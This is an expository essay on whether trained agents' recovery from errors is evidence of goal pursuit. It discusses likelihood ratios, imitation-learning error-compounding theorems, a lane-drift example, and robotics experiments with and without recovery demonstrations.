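# Error recovery as evidence of outcome-seeking in trained agents, and its confounds

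## Why recovery from error looks like goal pursuit

A trained agent is a computer program that acts in some environment, such as a warehouse, a video game or a desktop computer, by following a rule it learned from data rather than one a programmer wrote. It recovers from error when it resumes progress on its task after a mistake or an outside disturbance. Researchers study error recovery partly because they want reliable machines, and partly because it seems to be evidence about goals. An agent that keeps finishing its task in spite of interference looks like an agent that wants the task finished. Whether that reading is right matters because people can use it to predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has tried yet, and those predictions will fail if it is wrong.

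A robot arm is carrying a cup to a shelf when a bystander shoves the arm sideways. The arm stops, swings back and sets the cup on the shelf. Most people watching would say that the arm was trying to get the cup onto the shelf, and they would be more confident of this than before the shove. An undisturbed run could have been a fixed sequence of movements. After the shove, a fixed sequence would have released the cup in the wrong place, so observers rule it out. The most obvious remaining explanation is that the arm's movements are directed at getting the cup onto the shelf.

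People have long treated reaching the same end by different routes as a sign of purpose. The marine biologist E. S. Russell listed it among such signs in a 1945 book, in a chapter now abridged as Russell (2018), *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*. In goal-directed activity, he wrote, "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it". His cases include a dung beetle that loses both hind legs and keeps pushing its ball with its middle legs and the stumps. Nineteenth-century physiologists had already reasoned this way about headless frogs. Such a frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if the experimenter has amputated that foot, it often uses the left. Some of these physiologists concluded that the spinal cord acts with a purpose, though most people would not want to take the inference that far.

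Recovery is hard to interpret because many kinds of systems return to their course after a disturbance. The essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, despite perturbations along the way. A dog moved a few inches in its sleep still finds its water bowl, and builders replace walls that someone removes overnight. A ball in a valley also fits the definition, since it rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom can handle a wider range of disturbances than the ball alone. If a barrier blocks the slope, the ball stops there, but a good enough robot lifts it over.

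Philosophers call this the problem of overbreadth. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, review seven decades of attempts to define goal-directedness and find no consensus. Some definitions rely on flexible behaviour, and others on internal mechanism (negative feedback, or parts that correct for one another). Lee and McShea instead measure goal-directedness, in bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and in a person following a heat gradient. They warn that their scores alone cannot settle whether a system is goal-directed at all.

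### What outcome-seeking means

Evidence can count for or against outcome-seeking only if the term means something more definite than "looks purposeful". Outcome-seeking means choosing actions because of their expected result, so that the actions change when the result or the way to it changes. A habit, by contrast, is a response that a situation triggers regardless of where it will lead. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes the same distinction, separating goal-directed from habitual behaviour by the ability to act towards an objective. An outcome representation is an internal variable that stands for the result, and altering it redirects behaviour. If the robot arm has one, then changing the variable that stands for the shelf's position should make the arm move the cup somewhere else.

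Recovery is at most one part of goal pursuit. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama count compensating for perturbations, or switching to another strategy, among the minimal requirements for purposive behaviour. They also require that the agent begin the action in relation to a goal and end it appropriately, for instance by registering success or giving up coherently. An arm that recovered well from errors but kept pressing a cup against the wall after shelving it would not meet the requirement for ending the action.

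Some philosophers doubt that anyone can measure such a property objectively. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that a system's agency varies with an observer's other commitments. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, hold that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. The operational definition avoids some of this dispute, because an experiment can test whether the arm's movements change when the shelf moves. But someone still has to decide whether the result is the cup being on this shelf, on any shelf, or anywhere it will not fall.

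### How agents come by their behaviour

A policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Here it is usually a neural network. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Training sets the network's numerical weights, and two training methods matter most here.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy, here called an imitator, to reproduce a demonstrator's actions in the situations the demonstrator met. For example, a person steers a robot arm through the task of moving a cup many times, while software records each camera image and the movement that followed. Training then pushes the network's output for each image towards the recorded movement. This basic procedure doesn't check whether the cup reaches its destination.

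In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns a reward (say, one point when the cup is on the shelf), and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A reward-trained agent is the policy that results. Such an agent need not represent the shelf as its destination, even though its reward depended on the cup getting there, because a set of reactions that happens to bring the cup to the shelf in every training situation would earn the same reward.

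Either kind of agent learns only from the situations in its training. Coverage is the range of situations in the training data, and an off-distribution state is a situation unlike those in the data. If the demonstrations include many small sideways slips, a small shove leaves the arm within its coverage, even if the shove looks startling to a bystander. An arm that starts out holding the cup upside down may be well outside it. The dependence on coverage is easy to see in a retrieval policy, a simple kind of policy that finds the most similar training situation and repeats the actions stored with it.

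A perturbation is a deliberate change by the experimenter to the agent's state, its surroundings or the outcome. Most recovery experiments change the agent's state. An outcome-change test moves, replaces or removes the outcome and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

### Three things called recovery

After the shove, the arm might return to its earlier path, go back to the exact position it held when the bystander touched it, or put the cup on the shelf by any route. People call all three recovery, but they differ greatly as evidence of outcome-seeking.

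Lee and McShea call returning to the earlier path persistence. Their example is a homing torpedo that is diverted by a passing pod of whales and then resumes its course to the target ship. But a controller can return to a path without any information about what lies at the end of it. It only needs to store the trajectory and reduce its distance from it. If someone moved the shelf, this controller would still return to its old path and release the cup in midair. Lee and McShea's actual measure is more relevant, because it captures how much more often than chance the system moves towards the goal from wherever the disturbance left it.

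In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) use recovery to mean restoring an earlier state. They studied computer-use agents, programs that operate a desktop through mouse and keyboard. They took runs in which an agent had completed a task, stopped at an intermediate step, and had a separate policy take actions that led the run astray. The agent then carried on with no special instruction. Restoration counted only if the screen matched the earlier one and replaying the rest of the original actions from that point still completed the task. The second condition catches hidden damage, such as an altered configuration file that no screenshot shows.

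The agents did badly by this standard. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the strongest that Bang and colleagues tested (Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models), had limited success, and the best open-source agent, EvoCUA-32B, restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average. Explicit recovery policies, which aimed at a specified earlier state, did better by about 18 percentage points on average. But an agent can be fairly good at getting results while almost never restoring the earlier state, so the low figures don't show a lack of interest in the result. Someone who has typed a sentence in the wrong place, for example, can often fix the document without first returning it to how it was before the typing. In ordinary runs on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, EvoCUA-32B completed about 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 70%, though those runs did not start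 from the injected errors and so don't directly measure whether agents finish after a disturbance.

Only recovery that reaches the result, by whatever route, bears directly on outcome-seeking. An agent that acts to get the cup onto the shelf has no reason to return to its earlier path or position unless that is the easiest way to get the cup there. Even this kind of recovery is only evidence of outcome-seeking, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the success.

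### How much a recovery should change an observer's mind

The strength of the inference is a likelihood ratio:

P(recovery | outcome-seeking) / P(recovery | no outcome represented)

The top is the probability that the agent would recover if it were outcome-seeking. The bottom is the probability that it would recover if nothing inside it stood for the outcome. Bayes' rule says that an observer should multiply the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds. (A network could also represent the outcome and make no use of it. The calculation leaves that case out for simplicity.)

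Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a robot arm is outcome-seeking. In this invented example, an outcome-seeking arm would recover from a sideways shove 90% of the time, since arms sometimes drop things. An arm with no outcome representation, but with many similar slips in its training data, would recover 80% of the time. Seeing the arm recover should multiply the observer's odds by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the probability of outcome-seeking from 50% to 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%. The increase is small because both hypotheses predict recovery at similar rates.

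Ten independent recoveries at this ratio would give a combined ratio of about 3.2 and raise the probability to 0.76. But recoveries from ten shoves of the same kind provide less evidence than that, because they are far from independent. If the training data cover sideways slips, that explains all ten successes.

The closest precedent for this reasoning is *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which uses Bayes' rule with even prior odds to judge whether a triangle moving about a small grid with four coloured balloons is an agent or a device. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. An agent mostly takes the best moves towards one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. A triangle that wandered for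 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36 was also classified as an agent, while one that simply turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device.

Ratios that large depend heavily on the competing device being weak. A device that sees one cell ahead and remembers one move has no good way to produce a route through a corridor to a distant balloon. If it had a large network and thousands of recorded routes to that balloon, the ratio would fall towards one. Orseau and colleagues point to the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which plays at a high level without searching ahead. They think it is far simpler to describe that network as wanting to win than to list its weights. They may well be right, but this shows only which description is more convenient for an observer, not whether the network's moves would change if the definition of winning changed.

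### What spoils the comparison

Three confounds get in the way of the simple reading:

- Imitators copy recoveries from their demonstrations, because demonstrators slip and correct themselves while the recorder is running.
- Agents trained on reward often fail to recover in unfamiliar states, although they are the ones that observers most expect to seek a result.
- Flexible networks can replay or blend corrections from their training data without representing any outcome.

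Copying and blending both produce recovery without outcome-seeking, so they raise the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of recovery in an agent that isn't seeking an outcome. Failures by reward-trained agents weaken the evidence in a different way. If both these agents and imitators fail to recover from errors, recovery doesn't distinguish the two groups.

The meaning of a failure also becomes unclear. With the invented numbers above, a failed recovery would be stronger evidence than a successful one. An outcome-seeking arm fails 10% of the time and the other arm 20%, so a failure halves the odds of outcome-seeking and lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.33. A failure is this informative only if outcome-seekers rarely fail. In an off-distribution state where the outcome-seeking arm recovers 30% of the time and the other arm 20%, the likelihood ratio for a failure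 is 0.7 / 0.8, and the probability falls only to about 0.47.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. They found that language-model agents, including frontier models, did poorly in grid worlds they could see only in part, and kept retracing their steps needlessly. An agent that is pursuing the goal square but has lost track of its position would do the same, so Arghal and colleagues ran their study in grids that the agent could see in full.

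## What theory predicts about recovery

Since at least 2010, theorists of imitation learning have studied something close to the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of recovery without an outcome representation. They wanted to know how much damage a small copying error can do once an imitator acts on its own. That depends largely on whether the imitator recovers from mistakes, so many of their theorems are partly about recovery. In these theorems, recovery means getting back to states like the demonstrator's, which is closer to returning to a path than to reaching an outcome.

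### How small mistakes add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the objective of behaviour cloning as

minimise over π: E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π*)

Here π* is the demonstrator's policy, d(π*) is the distribution of states it visits, and the loss ℓ(s, π) is larger the more π differs from the demonstrator in state s. But once the imitator acts, its states come from d(π), the distribution its own actions produce. For example, if a robot arm grips a cup slightly off-centre, its next camera image shows a tilted cup, which may not appear in any demonstration.

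Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of this mismatch can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that in each of the demonstrator's states the imitator has a probability ε of choosing a different action. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument:

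1. Until it makes a mistake, the imitator stays in the demonstrator's states, so its chance of a mistake at each step is ε. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), which is at most ε.
2. Assume the worst about what follows: the mistake takes the imitator somewhere unfamiliar and it never gets back. It then loses at most 1 on that step and on every later one, or T − t + 1 in total.
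3. Multiplying the two and adding up over all t gives an expected extra cost of at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2, which is no more than T²ε.

With ε = 0.001, the agent in this worst case loses an average of about 4.9 steps out of 100. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the loss to about 18.8, nearly four times as much. If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

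The bound grows with the square of T only because it assumes that the imitator never recovers. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound without that assumption. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the demonstrator can correct the mistake within a few steps, u is small and doesn't grow with T.

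However, ε in this bound is the error rate in the states that the *imitator* visits, so a demonstrator's ability to recover doesn't help if the imitator never saw the demonstrator do it. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The imitator acts, the demonstrator labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken there, and the imitator trains again with these labels added to the data. After several rounds, the data include the imitator's own typical mistakes and the right responses to them. Because the labels are only actions, DAgger can teach an imitator to recover without supplying any information about what the task is for.

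### Coverage

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) measure coverage with a number C, such that the imitator visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator does. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. For a task of 100 steps with ε = 0.001, u = 3 and C = 5, that is 1.5 steps instead of 10. If the imitator reaches states that the demonstrator never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound is left. Spencer and colleagues conclude that there is effectively no way to recover from such states. They are right that recovery isn't guaranteed, but an imitator may still respond correctly there by luck.

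Spencer and colleagues also describe an easier case, in which the imitator's network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, so enough data can push ε to zero. They found that the standard benchmarks of the time all belonged to this case, and that plain behaviour cloning did very well on them. Such an imitator rarely has to recover from its own mistakes. That doesn't tell us what it would do after an experimenter's shove, which can put it in a state that neither it nor the demonstrator would have reached.

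The best-known recent guarantee leaves the same question open. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the length of the task need not matter at all if training minimises the log loss, −log π(a | s), a result that Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, take as a point of comparison. Added up along a demonstration, the log losses give the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator would choose that whole sequence of actions in the states shown. Training therefore favours policies that reproduce entire runs. If an imitator departs from the demonstrator in only 2% of runs, and a failed run costs 1 in total, then the average extra cost is at most 0.02, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. (The guarantee assumes that the total at stake doesn't grow with the length of the task, and that the policy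 doesn't get harder to learn.)

But the imitator achieves this by rarely making mistakes. The bound would still hold if it failed completely after every mistake. So an imitator could have a very high success rate over long, undisturbed runs without any ability to recover.

### Continuous actions and stability

These results count mistakes, which works much better for chess moves than for steering angles, because an imitator almost never outputs exactly the demonstrator's angle. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner gets within 1/n of the right function after n samples but still has zero probability of matching it exactly. For continuous actions like steering, the important questions are how large each error is and whether it grows or shrinks afterwards.

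Control theorists call a system exponentially stable if the effect of any disturbance, after a possible initial increase, shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step. The ball in the valley is roughly like this, at least if there is some friction. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that stability does not make imitation safe. They construct problems in which the system is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator's control, yet after T steps an imitator's errors in use can be at least 1.05^T times as large as its errors on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The result covers any imitator whose output is a smooth function of the current state, plus random noise of a fixed kind.

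The proof uses two possible worlds that produce identical demonstrations. The state has a forward and a sideways component, and near the origin, where the two worlds differ, the sideways component is zero in every demonstration. The imitator must still respond to a sideways error, for example with an action equal to k times the error. For one choice of constants, if the imitator copies the forward behaviour correctly, a sideways error is multiplied at each step by 1.5 + k in world A and by −0.875 + k in world B. Setting k to −1.5 removes the error in one step in world A, but in world B it makes the error 2.375 times as large and flips its sign. The best compromise is k = −0.3125, and even then the error grows by about 19% a step in both worlds.

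When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built on this idea, policies trained by plain behaviour cloning controlled it less well as training went on, even though their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy they tried, and so did taking no action, because the system settles if nothing interferes with it. An observer who saw only the system settling might well have concluded that the controller caused it.

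Compounding is worse if the system may be unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors can then double at every step, whatever method learns from the demonstrations. They also prove that plain behaviour cloning suffers only limited compounding if the demonstrator's states are sufficiently spread out, the policies are smooth, and the demonstrator itself keeps the system stable. Well-spread data include small sideways errors and the demonstrator's responses to them, so the imitator no longer has to guess k.

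In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse an easy way to get such data. They add random noise to the demonstrator's actions as they are carried out, but record the intended actions. If the dynamics are smooth and the demonstrator can recover, training on half noisy and half clean runs reduces the growth in error from exponential to roughly proportional to T. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, noise injection worked about as well as DAgger and needed only one round of data collection.

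Zhang and colleagues also study action chunking, in which the policy takes one observation, outputs a short sequence of actions and carries them all out before taking another. If the system is stable when left alone, fairly short chunks are enough to prevent errors from compounding. This sort of recovery is odd because the policy receives no information about errors during a chunk, so any error that shrinks does so because of the physics or some lower-level controller. Many robot arms have a controller that pulls the hand towards the position the policy last commanded. If someone shoves such an arm, it will swing back even if the policy has not detected the shove.

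Many current robot policies round continuous actions to a fixed set of values, which makes log loss usable but adds a small error at every step. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) show that the resulting drop in performance grows only polynomially with T if the dynamics are stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

These conditions concern which states the data contain, how smooth the policy is, and whether the system damps or amplifies errors. None of them concerns what the imitator represents, so an imitator that meets them can recover without representing any outcome.

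### A car drifting in its lane

A car that has drifted from the centre of its lane is simple enough to work through in full. Let x(t) be its offset from the centre in metres and a(t) the sideways correction at step t, so that

x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t)

The demonstrator removes half of the offset at each step, so a = −0.5x. The recordings contain only offsets between −0.2 m and 0.2 m. An experimenter then places the car 2 m from the centre, ten times further out than anything in the data.

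An imitator that fits a straight line, a = kx, will find k = −0.5, so it halves the offset at each step. Starting 2 m from the lane centre, it is 0.0625 m away after five steps. A retrieval policy instead repeats the demonstrator's move from the closest situation it has stored. Here that is an offset of 0.2 m, where the demonstrator moved −0.1 m, so the policy takes 18 steps to come within 0.2 m of the centre. Both cars recover, in the sense that they come back to the lane centre, but neither computes where its action will leave it.

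Now suppose the demonstrator was so good that the car never left the centre. Every recording has x = 0 and a = 0, so the line a = kx fits perfectly for any slope k. At each step the offset becomes (1 + k)x, so the car returns only if k is between −2 and 0. With k = +0.1, the 2 m offset grows to 3.2 m after five steps and 11 m after 18. Training with a bias towards small weights would give k = 0, and the car would drive parallel to the centre line indefinitely. This is a small version of the two-worlds problem, except that here one more observation would solve it. A recorded correction of −0.05 m at an offset of 0.1 m would fix k at −0.5.

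The slope is this easy to determine only because the imitator has to be a straight line. A neural network is far more flexible and could learn a curve such as a = −0.5x + 0.25x³. Within the range of the recordings, this curve never differs from the demonstrator by more than 0.002 m, which few training runs would detect. At 2 m, it steers the car *outwards* by 1 m. This policy brings the car back from any offset below about 1.41 m and loses it beyond that, but there is no sign of this boundary in the data.

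Recovery from 0.15 m is therefore interpolation. The recordings contain offsets like it, so any imitator that fits them well will recover roughly correctly. Recovery from 2 m is extrapolation, and it depends on how the particular network continues its function past the data. A large recovery rules out more explanations than a small one, and people tend to find it more impressive, but the straight-line imitator achieves it without representing an outcome, because the demonstrator's rule happens to be linear too.

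In a sense, the linear policy does have a target, since x = 0 is the lane centre. If road workers repainted the lane half a metre to the left, the measured offset would change and the car would follow the paint. But the target is there because an engineer chose to measure position from the lane centre. If the desired result became stopping at the kerb, the rule would still steer to x = 0. Whether to call this a very thin outcome representation or none at all is somewhat a matter of taste, but the policy certainly doesn't choose its actions by their expected results.

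Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, tested something close to this example in a driving simulator. An automatic driver produced 448 recordings, most 30 seconds long, each starting at a random point within 0.25 m of the lane centre and 3° of its direction. Kieto added no synthetic recovery examples. The imitator received the positions of upcoming points on the lane centre relative to the car, so its input effectively contained the offset, as in the toy example. Kieto saw the imitator recover from large deviations but did not measure how often, and notes that the random starts had put some slightly off-centre states into the data. Extrapolation from small corrections would be enough to explain the recoveries, but other explanations are possible.

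### Why reward need not produce recovery

Reward-trained agents might seem to be in a better position, since their training is at least about results. It is, but only in the states that they actually reach. Ross and colleagues write the total cost of a policy as

J(π) = T × E[C(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π)

where C(s, π) is the expected cost of the action that π takes in state s. Expected return has the same form, with rewards in place of costs. The average runs over the states that π itself visits, so what the policy would do anywhere else has no effect on it.

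Take a row of positions numbered from −2 to 3. The agent starts at 0, moves one place left or right at each step, and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches 3, which ends the run. Moving left from −2 leaves it at −2. Two policies for this row are:

| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | right | right | right | right | right |
| Policy B | left | left | right | right | right |

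Both policies go 0, 1, 2, 3 and earn the full reward in three steps, so comparing their returns could not distinguish them. If an experimenter places the agent at −1, policy A reaches the goal in four steps, while policy B walks to −2 and stays there. If there were a million unvisited positions instead of two, the policies could differ at every one.

Reward does favour recovery from disturbances that happen during training. If one run in ten began at −1, policy B's average return would fall to 0.9, which would give training a clear signal to correct the policy. If only one run in ten thousand began there, the average would be 0.9999, and the difference would probably be too small to distinguish from noise. So coverage matters here too, but it depends on the agent's own exploration and starting positions, whereas an imitator's coverage depends on the demonstrator.

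One reply to this argument is that textbooks often define an optimal policy as one that does best from *every* state, and such a policy would recover wherever recovery is possible. That is true, but policy B already has the highest possible return from the position where training starts, so raising the return from there will not turn it into policy A. Another reply is that a network does not learn each position separately. Having learned to go right at 0, 1 and 2, it would very likely go right at −1 too. It would be extrapolating, as the straight-line imitator did, but from the outside this would look the same as wanting to reach 3.

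An agent that represented position 3 as its goal, and could work out how to get there, would recover from −1 even if it had never been there in training. Reward training may produce agents like that, but the return cannot guarantee it, because policy B scores just as well.

### What the theorems leave open

An upper bound such as T²ε limits how much an imitator can lose, and actual imitators may lose far less. Kieto's simulated car makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. If it made a real mistake in one decision out of a thousand, T²ε would be 1,440 after a minute, which is uninformative because the car could lose at most 1,200. Yet Kieto reports that the car drove for hours, alone on the road, without a collision.

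The results in the other direction are also easy to over-read. Ross and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning's total error really is of order T²ε on some problems. But *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a learner needs only one demonstration to imitate perfectly. The exponential result likewise shows that bad cases exist for smooth policies that react only to the current state. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that avoid this failure in related cases. One compares its last action with what happened next, infers how the system responds, and cancels the error.

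Researchers disagree about why action chunking helps in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that policies that act at every step but on old observations perform about as well as chunked ones. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors usually mattered much less in its experiments than human demonstrators' partial reliance on earlier events, which a policy that sees only the present cannot copy.

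Researchers can measure a policy's stability instead of assuming it. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tests it on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. In many states, Goyal altered one action by a small random amount and tracked whether the gap from the undisturbed run grew or shrank, both when the remaining actions played out blindly and when the policy chose a new action at every step. Goyal could confidently say that the gap shrank in only a few states. Many states were inconclusive, and growth was common among the rest. Letting the policy respond rarely turned growth into confident shrinkage. Goyal concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly and not expect it to emerge from standard imitation.

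That finding concerns returning to a path after small errors, not reaching the result. None of these results shows what a particular network represents. An imitator can provably recover without representing an outcome, but a network trained to copy thousands of purposeful demonstrations might still represent one.

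## Recoveries copied from demonstrations

If imitators copy their recoveries from demonstrators' corrections, then removing those corrections from the data should remove the recoveries, even though the demonstrators' goal is unchanged. Several robotics groups have run similar experiments, mostly to make robots more reliable.

### Robots with and without recoveries in their data

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EgoRecovery*, trained robot arms on four tabletop tasks: putting a brush into a tube, sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, seating a disk in a groove and stacking two cubes. The basic training set was 50 clean demonstrations per task. In the recovery test, each run began just after a failed attempt, for example with the disk held near its groove but not in it. The arm had five minutes to finish the task and could retry repeatedly in that time, but it could not return to its starting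 pose.

| Training data for each task | Successes from a normal start | Successes after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 clean robot demonstrations | 30 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| The same, plus 300 clean recordings of human hands | 36 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| The same 50, plus 300 recordings of human hands recovering | 34 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| The same 50, plus 50 robot recoveries | 45 of 80 | 42 of 80 |

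The arm that saw only clean demonstrations completed the tasks more than a third of the time, so it often had the skill to seat a disk or stack a cube. But it never used that skill successfully after a failure. With fifty recovery demonstrations, it did so just over half the time.

The comparison is imperfect because the last policy had twice as many robot demonstrations as the first, and no policy was trained on 100 clean ones. More clean data would probably have helped somewhat, but it seems unlikely to have produced 42 recoveries when 300 clean human recordings produced none. Ge and colleagues also trained each policy only once, and the test failures were of the same kinds as those in the recovery data.

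We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much the likelihood ratio depends on the training data. Suppose that none of these arms represents an outcome, and that an outcome-seeking arm recovers 90% of the time, the figure invented earlier. If the data contain recoveries, the ratio for a successful recovery is 0.9 / 0.525, or about 1.7. If the data are clean, the chance of recovery without an outcome representation is probably below 4.6% (the top of the 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 80), so the ratio is about 20 or more. The same behaviour is therefore more than ten times as strong as evidence when the data are clean, and an observer who doesn't know what was in the training data can't tell which ratio applies.

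Ge and colleagues' full method recovered 68 times out of 80. Its network predicts how much correcting motion remains over the next short stretch, but not its direction, and a separate gate predicts whether the arm needs correcting. When they set the predicted amount to zero during testing, recovery fell from 85% to 65%, while success from normal starts stayed at 80%. Recovery therefore depended partly on an internal variable that represents the size of a correction rather than the result. A researcher who found such a variable without knowing how the network was trained could easily mistake it for a representation of a goal.

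### Learning to retry

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also kept the imitation objective and changed only the data, on longer tasks such as putting a shirt on a hanger. An operator watched the policy and took over when it was about to fail. The operator first moved the robot back to a situation familiar from earlier in the demonstrations, which often undid some progress, and then completed the step. After several rounds of this, the policies backed off and tried again without help. Across the rounds, the success rate rose roughly in line with the number of recoveries in successful runs. With five hours of data, the robot hung 78% of shirts, while an earlier system needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75% on a similar task.

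Retrying raises a robot's success rate even if its skill stays the same. If each attempt works 40% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). A robot that backs away from a shirt and tries again looks very determined, but its policy needs only to have learned to back off after a failed insertion and to make another attempt from the familiar position.

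Hu and colleagues also checked how often recoveries occur in ordinary data. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, 3.68% of episodes contained a return to an earlier, familiar state, and 16.58% contained a correction that moved the task forward from a bad state. Even these small fractions could amount to thousands of examples in a large dataset. An imitator may therefore have seen recoveries even if nobody collected them on purpose.

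Agents trained by imitation often get stuck when their demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. *FAR* (2026) describes robot policies that tend to repeat the same mistake after a failure, because demonstrations rarely cover the states that failures lead to.

Results from a contest in simulated household tasks are less clear. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that a single failed grasp ended many runs and that the demonstrations contained almost no recoveries. Adding 70 recovery segments raised the average score for setting up a coffee station from 0.267 to 0.367, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.131). Recovery data also raised success at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%, but as the main training run continued, the ordinary policy closed most of that gap without the recovery data.

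This could mean that recovery sometimes emerges from nearly clean demonstrations if training continues long enough. However, the scores measure task performance, not how often the policy recovered, so a policy that simply dropped fewer objects would show the same improvement.

### Flawless demonstrations and shaky hands

Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, built a task in which the demonstrations contain no mistakes. The learner moves through a branching tree with seven levels and earns reward for each move along the leftmost path, which every demonstration follows from top to bottom. At each step, however, there is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one the learner chose. One available action leads back up to the previous branching point, so the learner can undo a wrong turn.

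The chance that none of six moves is random is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so most runs will probably leave the demonstrated path. The cloned policy failed to get back, much like the worst case behind the T²ε bound, in which an imitator never recovers from its first mistake. Learners trained by inverse reinforcement learning did return to the path and earned more reward. This method infers a reward from the demonstrations, raising it for the demonstrator's moves and lowering it for the learner's, and then trains a policy on that reward in the simulator.

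The successful learner differed from the cloned policy in two ways. It had a learned reward, and it had also practised with shaky hands, so its training covered the wrong branches. An imitator given the label "go back up" at those branches would presumably have recovered too. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the cloned policy merely copied while the other learner wanted the result.

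We also can't use the tree to distinguish following the path from seeking the result, because the reward is for following the path. The trained policy is a table of preferences over moves at each point in the tree. Training adjusted those preferences according to expected results, but the agent can choose a move from the finished table without working out where it leads. The recoveries could therefore well be habits after training.

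The failure of cloning is also less informative than it looks. If the cloned policy is a table as well, it learns nothing from demonstrations of the leftmost path about what to do anywhere else. A neural network would extrapolate from the demonstrated states, correctly or not.

### Returning to a path without being told the result

An imitator can learn recovery even from demonstrations that contain none, if the training procedure supplies artificial errors. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes one such method, PARS, for policies that output 20 steps of movement at a time. During training, PARS adds an error to the robot's reading of its own position and requires only the last ten steps to match the demonstration, so the policy learns to use roughly the first ten to return to the demonstrated path.

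PARS adds no information about what the path is for, yet it raised average success on 51 simulated tasks by 7 to 12 percentage points for all six types of policy that Park and Lee tried. They report the best setting for each task, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Adding the same kind of error but requiring all 20 steps to match changed the averages by only about three points in either direction.

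In *Back to the Manifold*, Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) separated returning to familiar positions from doing the task even more clearly. They combined a cloned policy with a recovery rule that moves the robot's gripper towards positions that are common in the demonstrations, given a picture of the initial scene. The cloned policy takes over as the gripper reaches those positions. After the experimenters moved the gripper in a random direction, the cloned policy dropped a small object into a bin 10% of the time on its own and 70% of the time with the recovery rule. The system therefore completed the task more often because of a rule that only moves the gripper back towards where the demonstrator had been.

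The recoveries of Kieto's driving policy are harder to explain. Its demonstrations began only slightly off-centre, yet the car sometimes left the lane or even the road, steered back and continued along its route. Kieto also recorded special recovery routes, but did so a week after saving the policy, so they can't be the source. Kieto suggests that the policy may have generalised from the small corrections at the start of each demonstration, but does not claim that it recovers systematically.

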